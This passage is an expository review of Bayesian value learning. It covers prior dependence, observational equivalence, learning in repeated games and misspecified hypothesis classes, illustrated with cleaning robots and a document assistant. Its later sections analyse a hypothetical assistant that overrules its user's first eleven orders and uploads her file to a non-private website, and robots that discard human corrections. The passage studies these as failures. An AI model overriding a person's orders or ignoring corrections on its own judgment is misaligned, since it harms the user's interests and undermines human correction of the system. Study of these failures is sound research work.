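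These failures are avoidable, at least in the cases that statisticians understand. For the infinite die, a designer can choose any prior for a finite number of sides and extend it to the rest by "stick-breaking". This gives each further side a random fraction of the remaining probability. Under mild conditions on those fractions, the posterior converges to the true distribution, whatever it is. Diaconis and Freedman also recommend inventing possible datasets in advance, computing the posterior for each and revising the prior if a posterior looks absurd. Their theorems describe infinite samples, but they think, without having proved it, that the same trouble will appear in large finite ones.

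They grant that a statistician with a precise, carefully considered prior should use it and ignore failures to which she gives probability zero. But most people have only rough information and choose the rest of the prior for mathematical convenience. In high-dimensional problems, they write, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". The designer of a value learner is likely to be in this position. If so, the fact that her machine assigns probability one to its own success is not evidence that it will succeed.

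### Doubt about what the signals mean

Theorems about agreement usually assume that everyone knows how likely each signal is in each state of the world. For a value learner, this means knowing the observation model. Acemoglu and colleagues show that agreement can depend on that assumption holding exactly.

Suppose two robots from different manufacturers watch the same owner. The first assigns 99% probability to a model in which an owner who wants quiet presses the button after 80% of cleanings and an owner who wants speed presses it after 20%, each within half a percentage point. The second assigns 99% to a model with rates of 82% and 18%, with the same margin. Each robot assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the rate could be anything, in which case the presses reveal nothing about what she wants. The first robot's prior probability that she wants quiet is 1/3, and the second's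 is 2/3.

Suppose the owner presses the button 80% of the time. After 100 cleanings, neither robot can tell 80% from 82%, and both give the quiet hypothesis a probability above 99%. After 100,000 cleanings, the 80% robot is still confident. The 82% robot has learned that the rate is outside the range it expected, so it concludes that the button is uninformative and returns to its prior of 2/3. Both robots have the same data and make the same forecasts about future presses, but their disagreement about the owner is permanent.

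Following Acemoglu and colleagues, let r be the long-run share of presses and f(r | quiet) the probability density that a robot gave this share in advance, if the owner wants quiet. In the limit,

odds of quiet over speed = prior odds × f(r | quiet) / f(r | speed)

All the evidence together contributes one fixed factor, however many presses the robot records, so the prior never stops counting.

Before seeing any data, each robot is nearly certain that it will learn the truth and that the other will not. Making the doubt smaller may not help, because for any model with known signals, one can construct arbitrarily small doubts that leave a substantial disagreement for ever. Whether a particular kind of doubt does this depends on how quickly the probability an agent assigns to a press rate falls as that rate gets further from the one it expects. In one family of cases, disagreement persists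 if this probability falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and vanishes if it falls as fast as in a normal distribution.

They also prove that when the doubt is small, the agents nearly agree for a long middle period, which limits the practical importance of the result. At one cleaning a day, 100,000 cleanings would take more than 270 years, although a company pooling data from many homes would reach that number sooner.

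Doubt about signals can also help a learner notice when its evidence stops making sense. The robot in the earlier example kept reading habitual presses as a wish for quiet because it was certain of its observation model. In the paper's example, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there help a candidate's case for promotion, and five help more, but 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. A learner that can reason this way, however, depends permanently on its prior.

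### Questions that no amount of data settles

Some questions are harder to learn about than others, even for an agent with a generous prior. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, classifies these questions in response to an objection by the philosopher Gordon Belot. Convergence theorems imply that a Bayesian must be certain she will eventually reach the truth. Belot argues that this certainty is arrogant, because on some questions she fails for most of the data she might see.

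"Most" here has a topological meaning. A set of data sequences is nowhere dense if any finite run of observations can be extended to a longer finite run that no sequence in the set begins with. A countable union of such sets is topologically small, and a set is typical if its complement is small. A topologically small set can still have probability 1, as does the set of fair-coin sequences in which the share of heads tends to one half.

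No finite record can settle whether the owner will one day stop pressing the button for good, because she might always press it again or never press it again. A learner is open-minded in Belot's sense if, after any record, some continuations would bring its probability for "she stops" to at least one half and others would bring it below one half. Belot proves that such a learner fails to converge on the right answer for a typical sequence, even though it assigns probability 1 to converging on it.

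Zaffora Blando shows that if the prior gives positive probability to every finite record, the learner converges on every sequence for quantities that vary continuously with the data. These are quantities that a long enough record determines as closely as one likes, such as whether the owner presses the button at least once in her first 30 cleanings. But every sufficiently complex class of questions contains some for which failure is typical. No prior is open-minded about everything. For example, a learner that treats each press as a fair coin toss gives positive probability to every finite record but zero probability to the presses ever stopping for good.

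Whether any of this counts against Bayesians is disputed. The philosopher Simon Huttegger replies that topology describes closeness and limits, and doesn't determine which degrees of belief are rational. Even if he is right, the classification is useful to someone designing a value learner. A later change of mind could always overturn an answer about what a person will finally settle on, so that question looks more like the one about stopping than the one about 30 cleanings. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* calls for substantive restrictions on beliefs, based on experimental evidence about human behaviour, rather than relying on convergence alone.

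### Same forecasts, opposite acts

Suppose the owner always chooses the slow, quiet mode. She might dislike noise, or she might be worried about her wooden floor, which the fast mode scratches. Because the slow mode is both quiet and gentle, the two hypotheses predict the same choices with the same probabilities. Each observation then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and after n observations

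P(noise | D) / P(floor | D) = [P(noise) / P(floor)] × 1 × 1 × … × 1

If the robot's prior odds were 9 to 1 in favour of noise, they are still 9 to 1 after a million cleanings, because both hypotheses assign the same probability to what the robot observes. Statisticians call such hypotheses observationally equivalent.

Now two new attachments arrive, a silent disc that scratches and a loud brush that doesn't. If either mistake would be equally bad for the owner, the robot fits the disc, while a second robot with prior odds of 1 to 9 fits the brush. The two robots' forecasts about her use of the old modes have been identical since the first day, so they already had the agreement that the theorem guarantees. Acemoglu and colleagues make the general point that agreeing about future frequencies differs from agreeing about the underlying state that determines payoffs. A learner that is also unsure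 how a person turns her values into choices has many more pairs of hypotheses like these to tell apart.

The night worker's robot could recover from a prior of 1 in 1,000 after six button presses because its hypotheses predicted different behaviour. Here the hypotheses predict the same past cleanings, so no record of those cleanings can change their odds, and the robot's choice depends on the prior. Suppose the owner's loss would be 20 from a scratched floor and 1 from an hour of noise. With odds of 9 to 1 for noise, the disc has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the brush 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot chooses the brush even though noise is probably what bothers her. If the prior probability of the floor hypothesis is 1 in 1,000, the disc's expected loss is only 0.02, so the robot uses the disc and scratches the floor.

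This learner is better placed than one that is certain of a false hypothesis. With odds of 9 to 1, it still treats the other hypothesis as possible. Asking the owner would settle the matter, and so would her reaction to the first scratch, because the two hypotheses predict different reactions. If the robot's future observations include her reaction, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, and two robots that both consider both hypotheses possible will eventually agree. But the theorem does not bound how long agreement takes, and the robot has to choose an attachment before it sees how she reacts.

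### When agreement on forecasts is enough

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can reply that forecasts are what matter. Subjectivists in the tradition of the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage deny that there is an objective probability model for the learner to discover. Diaconis and Freedman offer them a precise counterpart to convergence on the truth. They show that, under certain continuity conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when every other Bayesian is sure that her forecasts will merge with those of someone who holds it. On this view, two robots that agree about everything the owner will do have little left to disagree about.

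The reply is sound for many tasks. A robot that only has to guess which of the two old modes she would choose tonight can ignore the difference between noise and floors. More generally, the odds between two hypotheses make no difference if both lead to the same act in every situation that will arise. The odds also matter little if mistakes do little harm and the person can see them, because the robot can act, watch her reaction and update.

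The reply fails if the options are new and the surviving hypotheses rank them differently, especially if the harm is permanent or the person can't see it. A machine that searches widely for the highest expected reward is more likely to find such options than one that keeps to familiar choices. The robot with two cleaning modes couldn't scratch the floor quietly until someone gave it the disc, but a robot that orders its own attachments could buy one before its owner had shown what she thought of it.

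## When the learner and the human must model each other

In the examples so far, the owner decides whether to press the button without considering what the robot will infer about her. A real owner would notice how the robot responds to her presses. If one press makes it clean quietly for a month, she will save the button for days when she really minds the noise. Her behaviour then depends on what she expects the robot to infer, and the robot should take this into account when it interprets a press. Its hypothesis class can contain the truth only if it includes a person who reasons about the robot.

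Game theorists studied this problem in repeated games, where a strategy is a rule that fixes a player's move after every possible history of play. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only her own. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who know their own payoffs, start with a prior over each other's strategies, and always play a best response to their current beliefs. If each prior contains a grain of truth, which here means positive probability on the strategy the opponent actually uses, the players learn to forecast each other and eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. The forecasting result generalises the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The equilibrium result is harder to prove, because a patient player can correctly forecast what will happen and still be wrong about what would have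 happened if she had acted differently.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a case that meets the grain of truth condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player does better in any single round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other defects, then defect forever". The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect forever. This strategy has the same form, so both priors contain a grain of truth. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

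### A best response outside the class

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that this happens in many repeated games. The 1996 working paper of the same title has a small example based on matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose each player assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: the other tosses a fair coin every round, always shows heads, or always shows tails.

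If the second player opens with heads, the first player's probability for "always heads" rises to 2/3 and her probability for "always tails" falls to zero, so heads becomes her best choice. If the second player opens with tails, her best choice is tails. Her best response is therefore to copy the second player's first coin from round two onwards. By the same reasoning, the second player's best response is to keep showing the opposite of the first player's opening coin. None of the three strategies reacts to the other player, so each player has given probability zero to the strategy the other will use.

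Suppose both open with heads. From round two, the first player shows heads and the second shows tails. The first player has now seen both heads and tails, which only the fair-coin hypothesis allows, so she becomes certain that her opponent is tossing a fair coin. She is still certain after 19 tails in a row, which a fair coin would produce about once in 500,000 attempts. She thinks nothing she does can improve her chances, so she keeps showing heads and keeps losing. Whatever the players show first, one of them ends up in this position. She would avoid this if, like the players in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, she tested her hypothesis against recent play and replaced it when it failed.

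Adding the missing strategies doesn't solve the problem. For any deterministic strategy the first player uses, the second player can follow the same rule and show the opposite coin, which beats it in every round. Written as a computer program, this counter-strategy is only a few lines longer, so it would be odd for a class to include one and leave out the other. If the first player can learn to predict every strategy in the class, she can learn to predict this one. She would then see that she was going to lose every round and switch, so her original strategy wasn't a best response. Randomising doesn't help, because a random strategy is a best response only if every deterministic strategy it mixes is one too.

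Nachbar proves this for any class that meets a condition called neutrality, which requires, among other things, that the class treat both players alike and include simple variants of its own members. Classes defined by a limit on memory or complexity usually qualify. So does the class of all strategies that a deterministic computer program can carry out. In matching pennies and many other games, no strategy in that class is even an approximate best response, after every history, to a prior that covers the whole class. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the impossibility result. Players still succeed in predicting each other if their beliefs are already in equilibrium when play begins, but then learning doesn't explain how they reached equilibrium.

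The failure doesn't require a conflict of interest. In another of Nachbar's examples, the players start with the same beliefs as before, but both win if the coins match and both lose if they don't. If one opens with heads and the other with tails, each then copies the other's first coin, and they mismatch in every round that follows. Each has seen the other change once, so each is certain that the other is choosing at random. Nachbar notes that real players might escape this pattern by finding a way to talk.

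Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that Nachbar requires too much, since players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This is encouraging for assistance games, which are closer to coordination games than to matching pennies because the human and the robot receive the same reward.

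### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a negative result that doesn't depend on the choice of prior, or even on players using Bayes' rule. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a snack or drink, and which one depends on the coins they showed. Neither player knows how much the other values each outcome. These values are drawn at random from a continuous range, once, before play begins.

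The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If one player is certain to show heads, an opponent who predicts well expects this and makes a definite choice too. But no pair of definite choices is stable in this game, because one player would always rather switch. For both to predict well, at least one must intend to randomise, which a rational player does only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If B forecasts that A will show heads with probability 0.127, for example, B is indifferent only if her values for the four outcomes satisfy one exact equation containing that number. After any finite number of rounds, only finitely many forecasts are possible, so there are only finitely many such equations, and values drawn from a continuous range satisfy any of them with probability zero.

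Foster and Young extend the result to patient players, who could in principle recognise complicated patterns in each other's behaviour. If the range of possible values is narrow enough, for almost every draw at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never comes close to equilibrium. An outside observer might not notice, because the overall frequencies of heads and tails can still match the equilibrium.

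The theorem concerns players with almost opposite interests and independent private values, so it doesn't apply to a robot whose only objective is to satisfy its owner. It is more relevant to a machine whose users compete for its help or try to outwit it.

### Reflective oracles

A player's best response depends on what the other player's program will do, which may in turn depend on a prediction of what the first player will do. Leike and colleagues resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" These programs can toss coins and consult the oracle, so a program can query the oracle about its own output. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p, and no if it is below p and the program always gives an output. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can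 answer at random.

Allowing the oracle to answer randomly prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

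The hypothesis class consists of everything a program with access to the oracle can compute, which includes every ordinary computable strategy. An agent can put a prior on this class, such as Solomonoff's, which favours short programs. To choose between two actions, it asks the oracle which has the higher expected value. Since the agent is a program with access to the oracle, its own strategy is in the class. Two such agents give each other's strategies positive probability, so if they know which game they are playing and act optimally, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies.

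This class seems to avoid Nachbar's impossibility result because it isn't neutral. Neutrality requires that a class containing a random strategy also contain a deterministic version of it. Here the agent may rely on the oracle's random answers to break ties, and Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal strategies usually can't be computed even with the oracle.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. At stage k, the program takes the first k questions on a fixed list, runs each program those questions concern for at most k steps, and looks for rounded answers consistent with the results. If it later finds that these answers have no consistent extension, it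 revises them. By stage ten there are about 10^30 possible sets of rounded answers, though the search need not visit them all. The construction shows that a class with a grain of truth can exist, but it is far from a practical design.

A grain of truth is also not enough if the agents have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that are playing matching pennies without knowing it. The first is almost certain that departing from the repeating sequence heads, heads, tails will leave it with zero reward forever. The second believes the same about showing anything but heads. The second agent wins when the coins differ, which happens in only one round in three, although it could win every round by showing the opposite of the first agent's sequence. Because of these beliefs, neither agent experiments, so neither learns that it is wrong.

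Thompson sampling provides enough experimentation to fix this, because its random draws sometimes lead an agent to try actions it expects to go badly. Leike and colleagues show that agents using it over this class converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable game, and the proofs are in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). However, the guarantee compares an agent's prospects with the best it could still achieve from its present position, so an agent can satisfy it even after doing permanent damage while experimenting.

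Wyeth and colleagues (2025) develop this approach in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. For unknown games, they show that the Thompson-sampling versions of Bayes-optimal strategies belong to the strategy class, so agents give them positive probability too. They use the same methods to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour. Even a class this large would guarantee only that a value learner can forecast its owner's behaviour, not that it understands her reasons.

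### Interpreting a person who teaches

Without an oracle, a designer has to decide how many levels of mutual reasoning to give the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines the first two levels. A literal person pursues her objective, while a pedagogic person chooses actions to teach her objective to a robot that takes her literally. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic.

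In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, then sees someone use the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3, and a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero.

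If the person is pedagogic and the grass is forbidden, the literal robot concludes too little from one walk, but after five walks on the pavement it gives only a 3% probability to the grass being permitted. If she is literal and just happened to take the pavement, one walk is enough for the pedagogic robot to wrongly rule out that the grass is permitted. A more realistic model would allow for some noise in her choices, so the robot would not be certain, but it would still read too much into her choice.

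Milli and Dragan prove that the same asymmetry holds in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the robots that respond best to each, and U the shared payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the last because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one requires only the assumption that a person who tries to teach the literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't. So treating a literal person as pedagogic is never better than treating a pedagogic person as literal. The proof doesn't establish how large the difference is.

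To test this on real behaviour, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment by the psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. People in the other group were also told that another person would watch their demonstration and then act in a separate grid, and that they would receive this learner's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations to both robots and measured how often each robot's most probable reward function was the true one.

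Treating literal people as pedagogic was again the worse mistake, and the difference was statistically significant. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers departed from the model. These participants thought they were teaching another person, and people who knew they were teaching a robot might teach differently.

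Part of the gap seems to arise because some people in the teaching group didn't behave like teachers. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But even after that drop, the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

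A half-and-half mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it inferred their objectives no more accurately. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example of nine demonstrations, three from people with one objective and six from people with another. In each group, a third of the demonstrations show the same ambiguous action. A model with exactly those frequencies leaves the robot undecided whenever it sees that action. A second model wrongly doubles the action's frequency for the second objective. The nine demonstrations are only a quarter as probable under this model, but it makes the robot favour the second objective when it sees the ambiguous action, which is correct in two of the three ambiguous cases.

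The wrong observation model helps here because the robot's prior is also wrong, and the two errors exactly cancel. The robot assumes the two objectives are equally common, but the second is twice as common in the data. If a designer corrected only the observation model, the robot's inferences would get worse.

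## When the true objective is not among the hypotheses

Milli and Dragan's robots could misinterpret a teacher, but her objective was always one of the eight reward functions they considered, so a better interpretation of her actions could have identified it. If the hypothesis class omits her objective, the learner attributes her behaviour to whichever hypothesis correlates with what she wants, and it makes bad choices for her wherever the two differ.

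### A taste for slowness

Suppose a software assistant chooses how to process its user's documents. She cares only about privacy, but the assistant represents only speed. Its three hypotheses are that she wants speed, wants slowness, or does not care about speed. Any learner that puts a weight on speed and lets the weight be negative includes the hypothesis that she wants slowness. Suppose also that β = 1 and that a user who wants speed or slowness values her preferred option at 1 more than the other. A user who wants slowness then picks the slower of two options 73% of the time, compared with 27% for one who wants speed and 50% for one who does not care.

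The user makes 20 choices, each between a private service and one that isn't, and always picks the private one. It is the slower of the two in 16 cases and the faster in four. Each slow choice adds ln(0.731/0.269) = 1 nat to the log odds of "wants slowness" over "wants speed", and each fast choice subtracts 1:

log odds over "wants speed" = 16 − 4 = 12 nats, or about 163,000 to 1

Compared with "does not care about speed", a slow choice adds ln(0.731/0.5) ≈ 0.380 and a fast one subtracts 0.620:

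log odds over "does not care" = 16 × 0.380 − 4 × 0.620 ≈ 3.6 nats, or about 37 to 1

If the three hypotheses started out equally likely, the assistant is now 97% sure that she wants slowness. Of the three, this hypothesis has the smallest KL divergence from her behaviour, so more choices like these will only make the assistant more confident.

Now she has a file to convert, either on a slow website that keeps a copy of everything or with a fast program on her own computer. The assistant expects the website to be worth about 0.97 more to her, so it uploads the file. Until now it had seemed quite good at predicting her choices, since always choosing the slower service matches 80% of them.

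The assistant also has almost no reason to check with her first. By its own calculation, a truthful answer to "speed or slowness?" is worth about 0.000006, and a question about privacy is worth nothing, because all its hypotheses predict the same answer. Yet if the assistant had also considered "wants privacy", with the same difference of 1, the choices already on record would have favoured it over "wants slowness" by about 55 to 1. The two hypotheses predict the 16 slow choices equally well, but each of the four fast ones favours privacy by 1 nat.

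### Overruling a reasonable order

The user might try to fix this by ordering the assistant to use the fast program. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can refuse orders. In each round of the paper's supervision game, a person orders an action, and the robot then takes any action it chooses. Both want the same reward, a weighted sum of the action's features, but only the person knows the weights. Her orders follow the Boltzmann model, so she sometimes orders something that isn't best for her. The paper measures the robot's obedience (the probability that it follows the order) and its autonomy advantage (the extra reward it expects to earn compared with following every order).

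If the robot's model is right, its best policy is to take the action with the highest reward under the posterior mean of the weights. The autonomy advantage of this policy is never negative, because the robot can always follow the order if that looks best. The policy is the same as blind obedience only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, a robot that learns the true weights eventually follows her orders only when they are optimal, and the more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains by disobeying her.

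That argument relies on the robot's model. The assistant's model has no place for privacy, so the assistant cannot learn that she cares about it. Instead, it treats an order for the fast program as a mistake that people who want slowness make 27% of the time. Each such order takes 1 nat off the 12 in favour of slowness over speed, so the assistant overrules her first eleven orders, is indifferent at the twelfth, and obeys from the thirteenth onwards. By then it is about 96% sure that she does not care about speed, which is true. It obeys only because the remaining 4% or so of its belief favours her wanting speed over her wanting slowness.

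Milli and colleagues simulated the general case. At the start of each episode they drew the person's weights on 10 features from a standard normal distribution, and in each round they drew the features of 10 available actions the same way. Her noise level corresponds to β = 0.5 (2 in their paper, which defines β as the inverse of the one used here). The robot acted on its maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make her past orders most probable. With the right features, its obedience fell as it learned and its advantage rose towards the maximum.

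Milli and colleagues then varied how many features the robot represented. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it would have with the right model, and its advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, and still did better than one that always obeyed. Its hypothesis class still contained the true objective, with zero weights on the irrelevant features, so it eventually reached the maximum advantage. They conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. However, the extra features in the simulation were random numbers unrelated to anything else, while real features tend to be correlated.

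A robot can also be wrong about how noisy the person is. This error doesn't change the actions of a maximum-likelihood robot, because the likelihood depends only on the ratio of the weights to the noise. But a robot that averages over a posterior will rely too much on its prior if it thinks the person's orders are noisier than they are.

### Testing single orders

The robot in the supervision game can sometimes detect that it lacks a feature. Suppose the assistant's user chooses among a slow, a medium and a fast service, and orders the medium one because it is private. No weight on speed makes medium the best choice, since a positive weight favors the fast service and a negative weight favors the slow one. Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if some set of weights makes it the best available. They prove that a maximum-likelihood robot with a generous limit on the size of the weights,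 after seeing only one order, follows it if and only if it is undominated. This isn't true of a robot that uses the posterior average, because its prior can outweigh a single order.

The robot can test whether it is missing features. It obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten rounds in the simulations. After each order, it infers weights from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the action it was ordered to take. With the right features, the two actions should almost always match. If they match too rarely, the robot concludes that it is missing features and keeps obeying for good. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot earned more than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and did just as well when none were.

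The test can fail to detect a missing feature when the robot represents almost as many features as there are actions. Each available action is a point whose coordinates are its features, and an order is undominated if its point is a corner of the smallest convex shape containing all the points. With ten actions, a robot that represents one feature can explain only orders for the action with the highest or lowest value of that feature. Ten random points in nine dimensions are all corners, so a robot that represents nine of the ten features can explain any single order, and the test can't detect that the tenth is missing. The test also wouldn't help the assistant in the first example, whose user always chose between two services, because some weight on speed explains either choice.

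### Estimating how well any hypothesis fits

Bobu and colleagues look for misfit in the noise. Their robot is the arm that carries cups for someone who wants them close to the table. A standard learner fixes β in advance, which amounts to deciding beforehand how closely the person's behaviour will match one of the hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β along with the objective:

P(θ, β | D) ∝ P(D | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

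If some θ in the class is right, the person's actions will be close to the best ones for that θ, and the posterior will favour it together with a high β. If no θ can explain her actions without a low β, the class probably lacks what she cares about. This comparison requires fixing the overall size of the weights in θ, because doubling the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

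A low β also limits what the robot learns about θ. At β = 0 people choose at random, so if there are m actions and the robot sees n choices, then for every θ

P(D | θ, β = 0) = (1/m)ⁿ

When β = 0, the likelihood of the data D does not depend on θ, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule, leaving P(θ | D, β = 0) = P(θ). The more posterior probability is on values of β near zero, the closer the robot's beliefs about θ stay to its prior.

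The document assistant example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the private service is the slower one in only 13 of the 20 choices, and that the assistant starts with equal probabilities on speed and slowness. With β fixed at 3, the 13 slow choices and seven fast ones give 3 × (13 − 7) = 18 nats of evidence for slowness, or odds of about 66 million to 1. If the assistant instead divides its prior equally between β = 0 and β = 3, the choices are about 3,300 times as probable under β = 0 as under a preference for slowness with β = 3. The assistant therefore concludes that the services' speed doesn't explain her choices, and its probability for slowness stays at 0.50. If it also allows β = 1, with an equal share of the prior, that probability rises to 0.74, because a mild preference for slowness fits 13 slow choices out of 20 fairly well.

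In the first set of experiments, 12 people guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's objectives were mixtures of three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 mixtures and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

When the experimenters asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to infer the right objective with a high β. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot used all 12 together, it still inferred the right objective, but the most probable β fell from about 100 to about 1.

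People then demonstrated keeping the cup away from their own body, which none of the robot's features captured. The posterior was spread over all 19 objectives at the lowest values of β, as it should have been. In a third case, people got the same instruction but started from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided their body also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took a short path past the laptop, and the robot inferred a low β from those. With all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was low again, though the laptop hypothesis was still slightly more probable than any other.

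In the last case the robot did have the right feature, closeness to the table, but people were bad at demonstrating it. The objective adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path drops straight down and then runs along just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot could not clearly identify the objective from one such demonstration and needed all 12.

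### Learning less from a push

A robot can also learn from a person who pushes it while it works. It then needs an answer within moments, and the full joint calculation is too slow. Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on effort. Let u be the person's push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount. Then

β̂ = k / [2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

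where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ reflects how much people dislike effort. If someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, she wastes little effort and β̂ is high. If she pushes sideways to get the cup away from her body and it happens to dip, a much gentler push would have lowered it by the same amount. β̂ is then low, and the robot infers that she probably didn't mean to change the height. It multiplies the usual change in its weights by the probability that one of its features explains the push. Another 12 people each gave the arm a single push in each of several trials, and β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature they were correcting.

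The user study compared this method with ordinary learning at a fixed β. Its 12 participants were aged 18 to 30. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot represented the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. The experimenters chose the objective and showed each participant both the faulty path and the path to teach.

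When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought the features of its path significantly closer to those of the desired path than keeping β fixed did (p = 0.001). With β fixed, the robot learned the wrong weights. When people pushed to keep the cup upright, for instance, it changed the weight it gave to distance from the table, and its path began to oscillate. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants agreed that estimating β led to less unintended learning, but they did not rate it significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted, as one would expect, because a robot that ignores a push doesn't learn what the push was for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) had already reported this user study, so the two papers amount to one experiment.

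The two groups differ on what a robot should do once it finds that none of its hypotheses fit. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask, while one carrying out its own task near a person could discard the push and continue. Milli and colleagues have their robot give up its own judgement and obey. Discarding a correction seems fine when the worst result is a badly carried cup. But value uncertainty was meant to make a machine treat a correction as evidence against its plan, and this robot continues with its plan because none of its hypotheses explain the correction. Returning to its prior isn't safe either, since the prior covers the same incomplete list of objectives. A document assistant that goes back to equal probabilities on speed and slowness has no preference between the website and the program, and still can't take into account that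 one of them is private.

### Misfit that looks like slight noise

The user in the first example chose the slower service in 16 cases out of 20. If the assistant estimates β along with her objective, the best-fitting value for "wants slowness" is ln(16/4) ≈ 1.39, higher than the 1 it had assumed. It concludes that she pursues slowness a little more carefully than most people would. The assistant had, in effect, already considered β = 0, because "does not care about speed" makes the same predictions, and her choices favored "wants slowness" over that hypothesis by 37 to 1.

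A person may want something outside the hypothesis class while one of the robot's hypotheses still explains her behaviour fairly well. The robot then mistakes the misfit for slight noise. Bobu and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. A richer class makes the problem worse because it is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that fits. In an extreme case, a learner fits weights on 20 features to 20 choices, each between two options. Unless the feature differences between the options are linearly dependent, some set of weights explains every choice perfectly, even if the person tossed a coin each time. Only more varied evidence helps, since a wrong hypothesis that explains every choice in one setting will often fail in another.

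Following the advice to give robots more features makes it less likely that the true objective is missing from the hypotheses, but it also makes it harder to notice when the objective is missing.

Statisticians have a more general tool, the posterior predictive check. The analyst picks a summary of the data, simulates many new datasets from the fitted model, and sees whether the real summary looks typical of the simulated ones. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that such checks are central to good Bayesian practice and that applying Bayes' rule doesn't include them. A check doesn't require a rival hypothesis, so the learner that settled on 40% heads for a fair coin would immediately fail one.

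Whether a check finds a problem depends on which summary of the choices it uses. The assistant's simulated users choose the slower service about 15 times in 20, give or take two, so the user's 16 looks normal. But the 20 choices could be five different choices repeated four times each, with the user deciding each one the same way every time. Simulated users who want slowness often reverse themselves, and only about 1 in 500 is this consistent. The assistant could calculate consistency without referring to privacy, and the result would show that her departures from slowness aren't random. Someone has to think of checking consistency, though, and the result wouldn't show that privacy is the reason.

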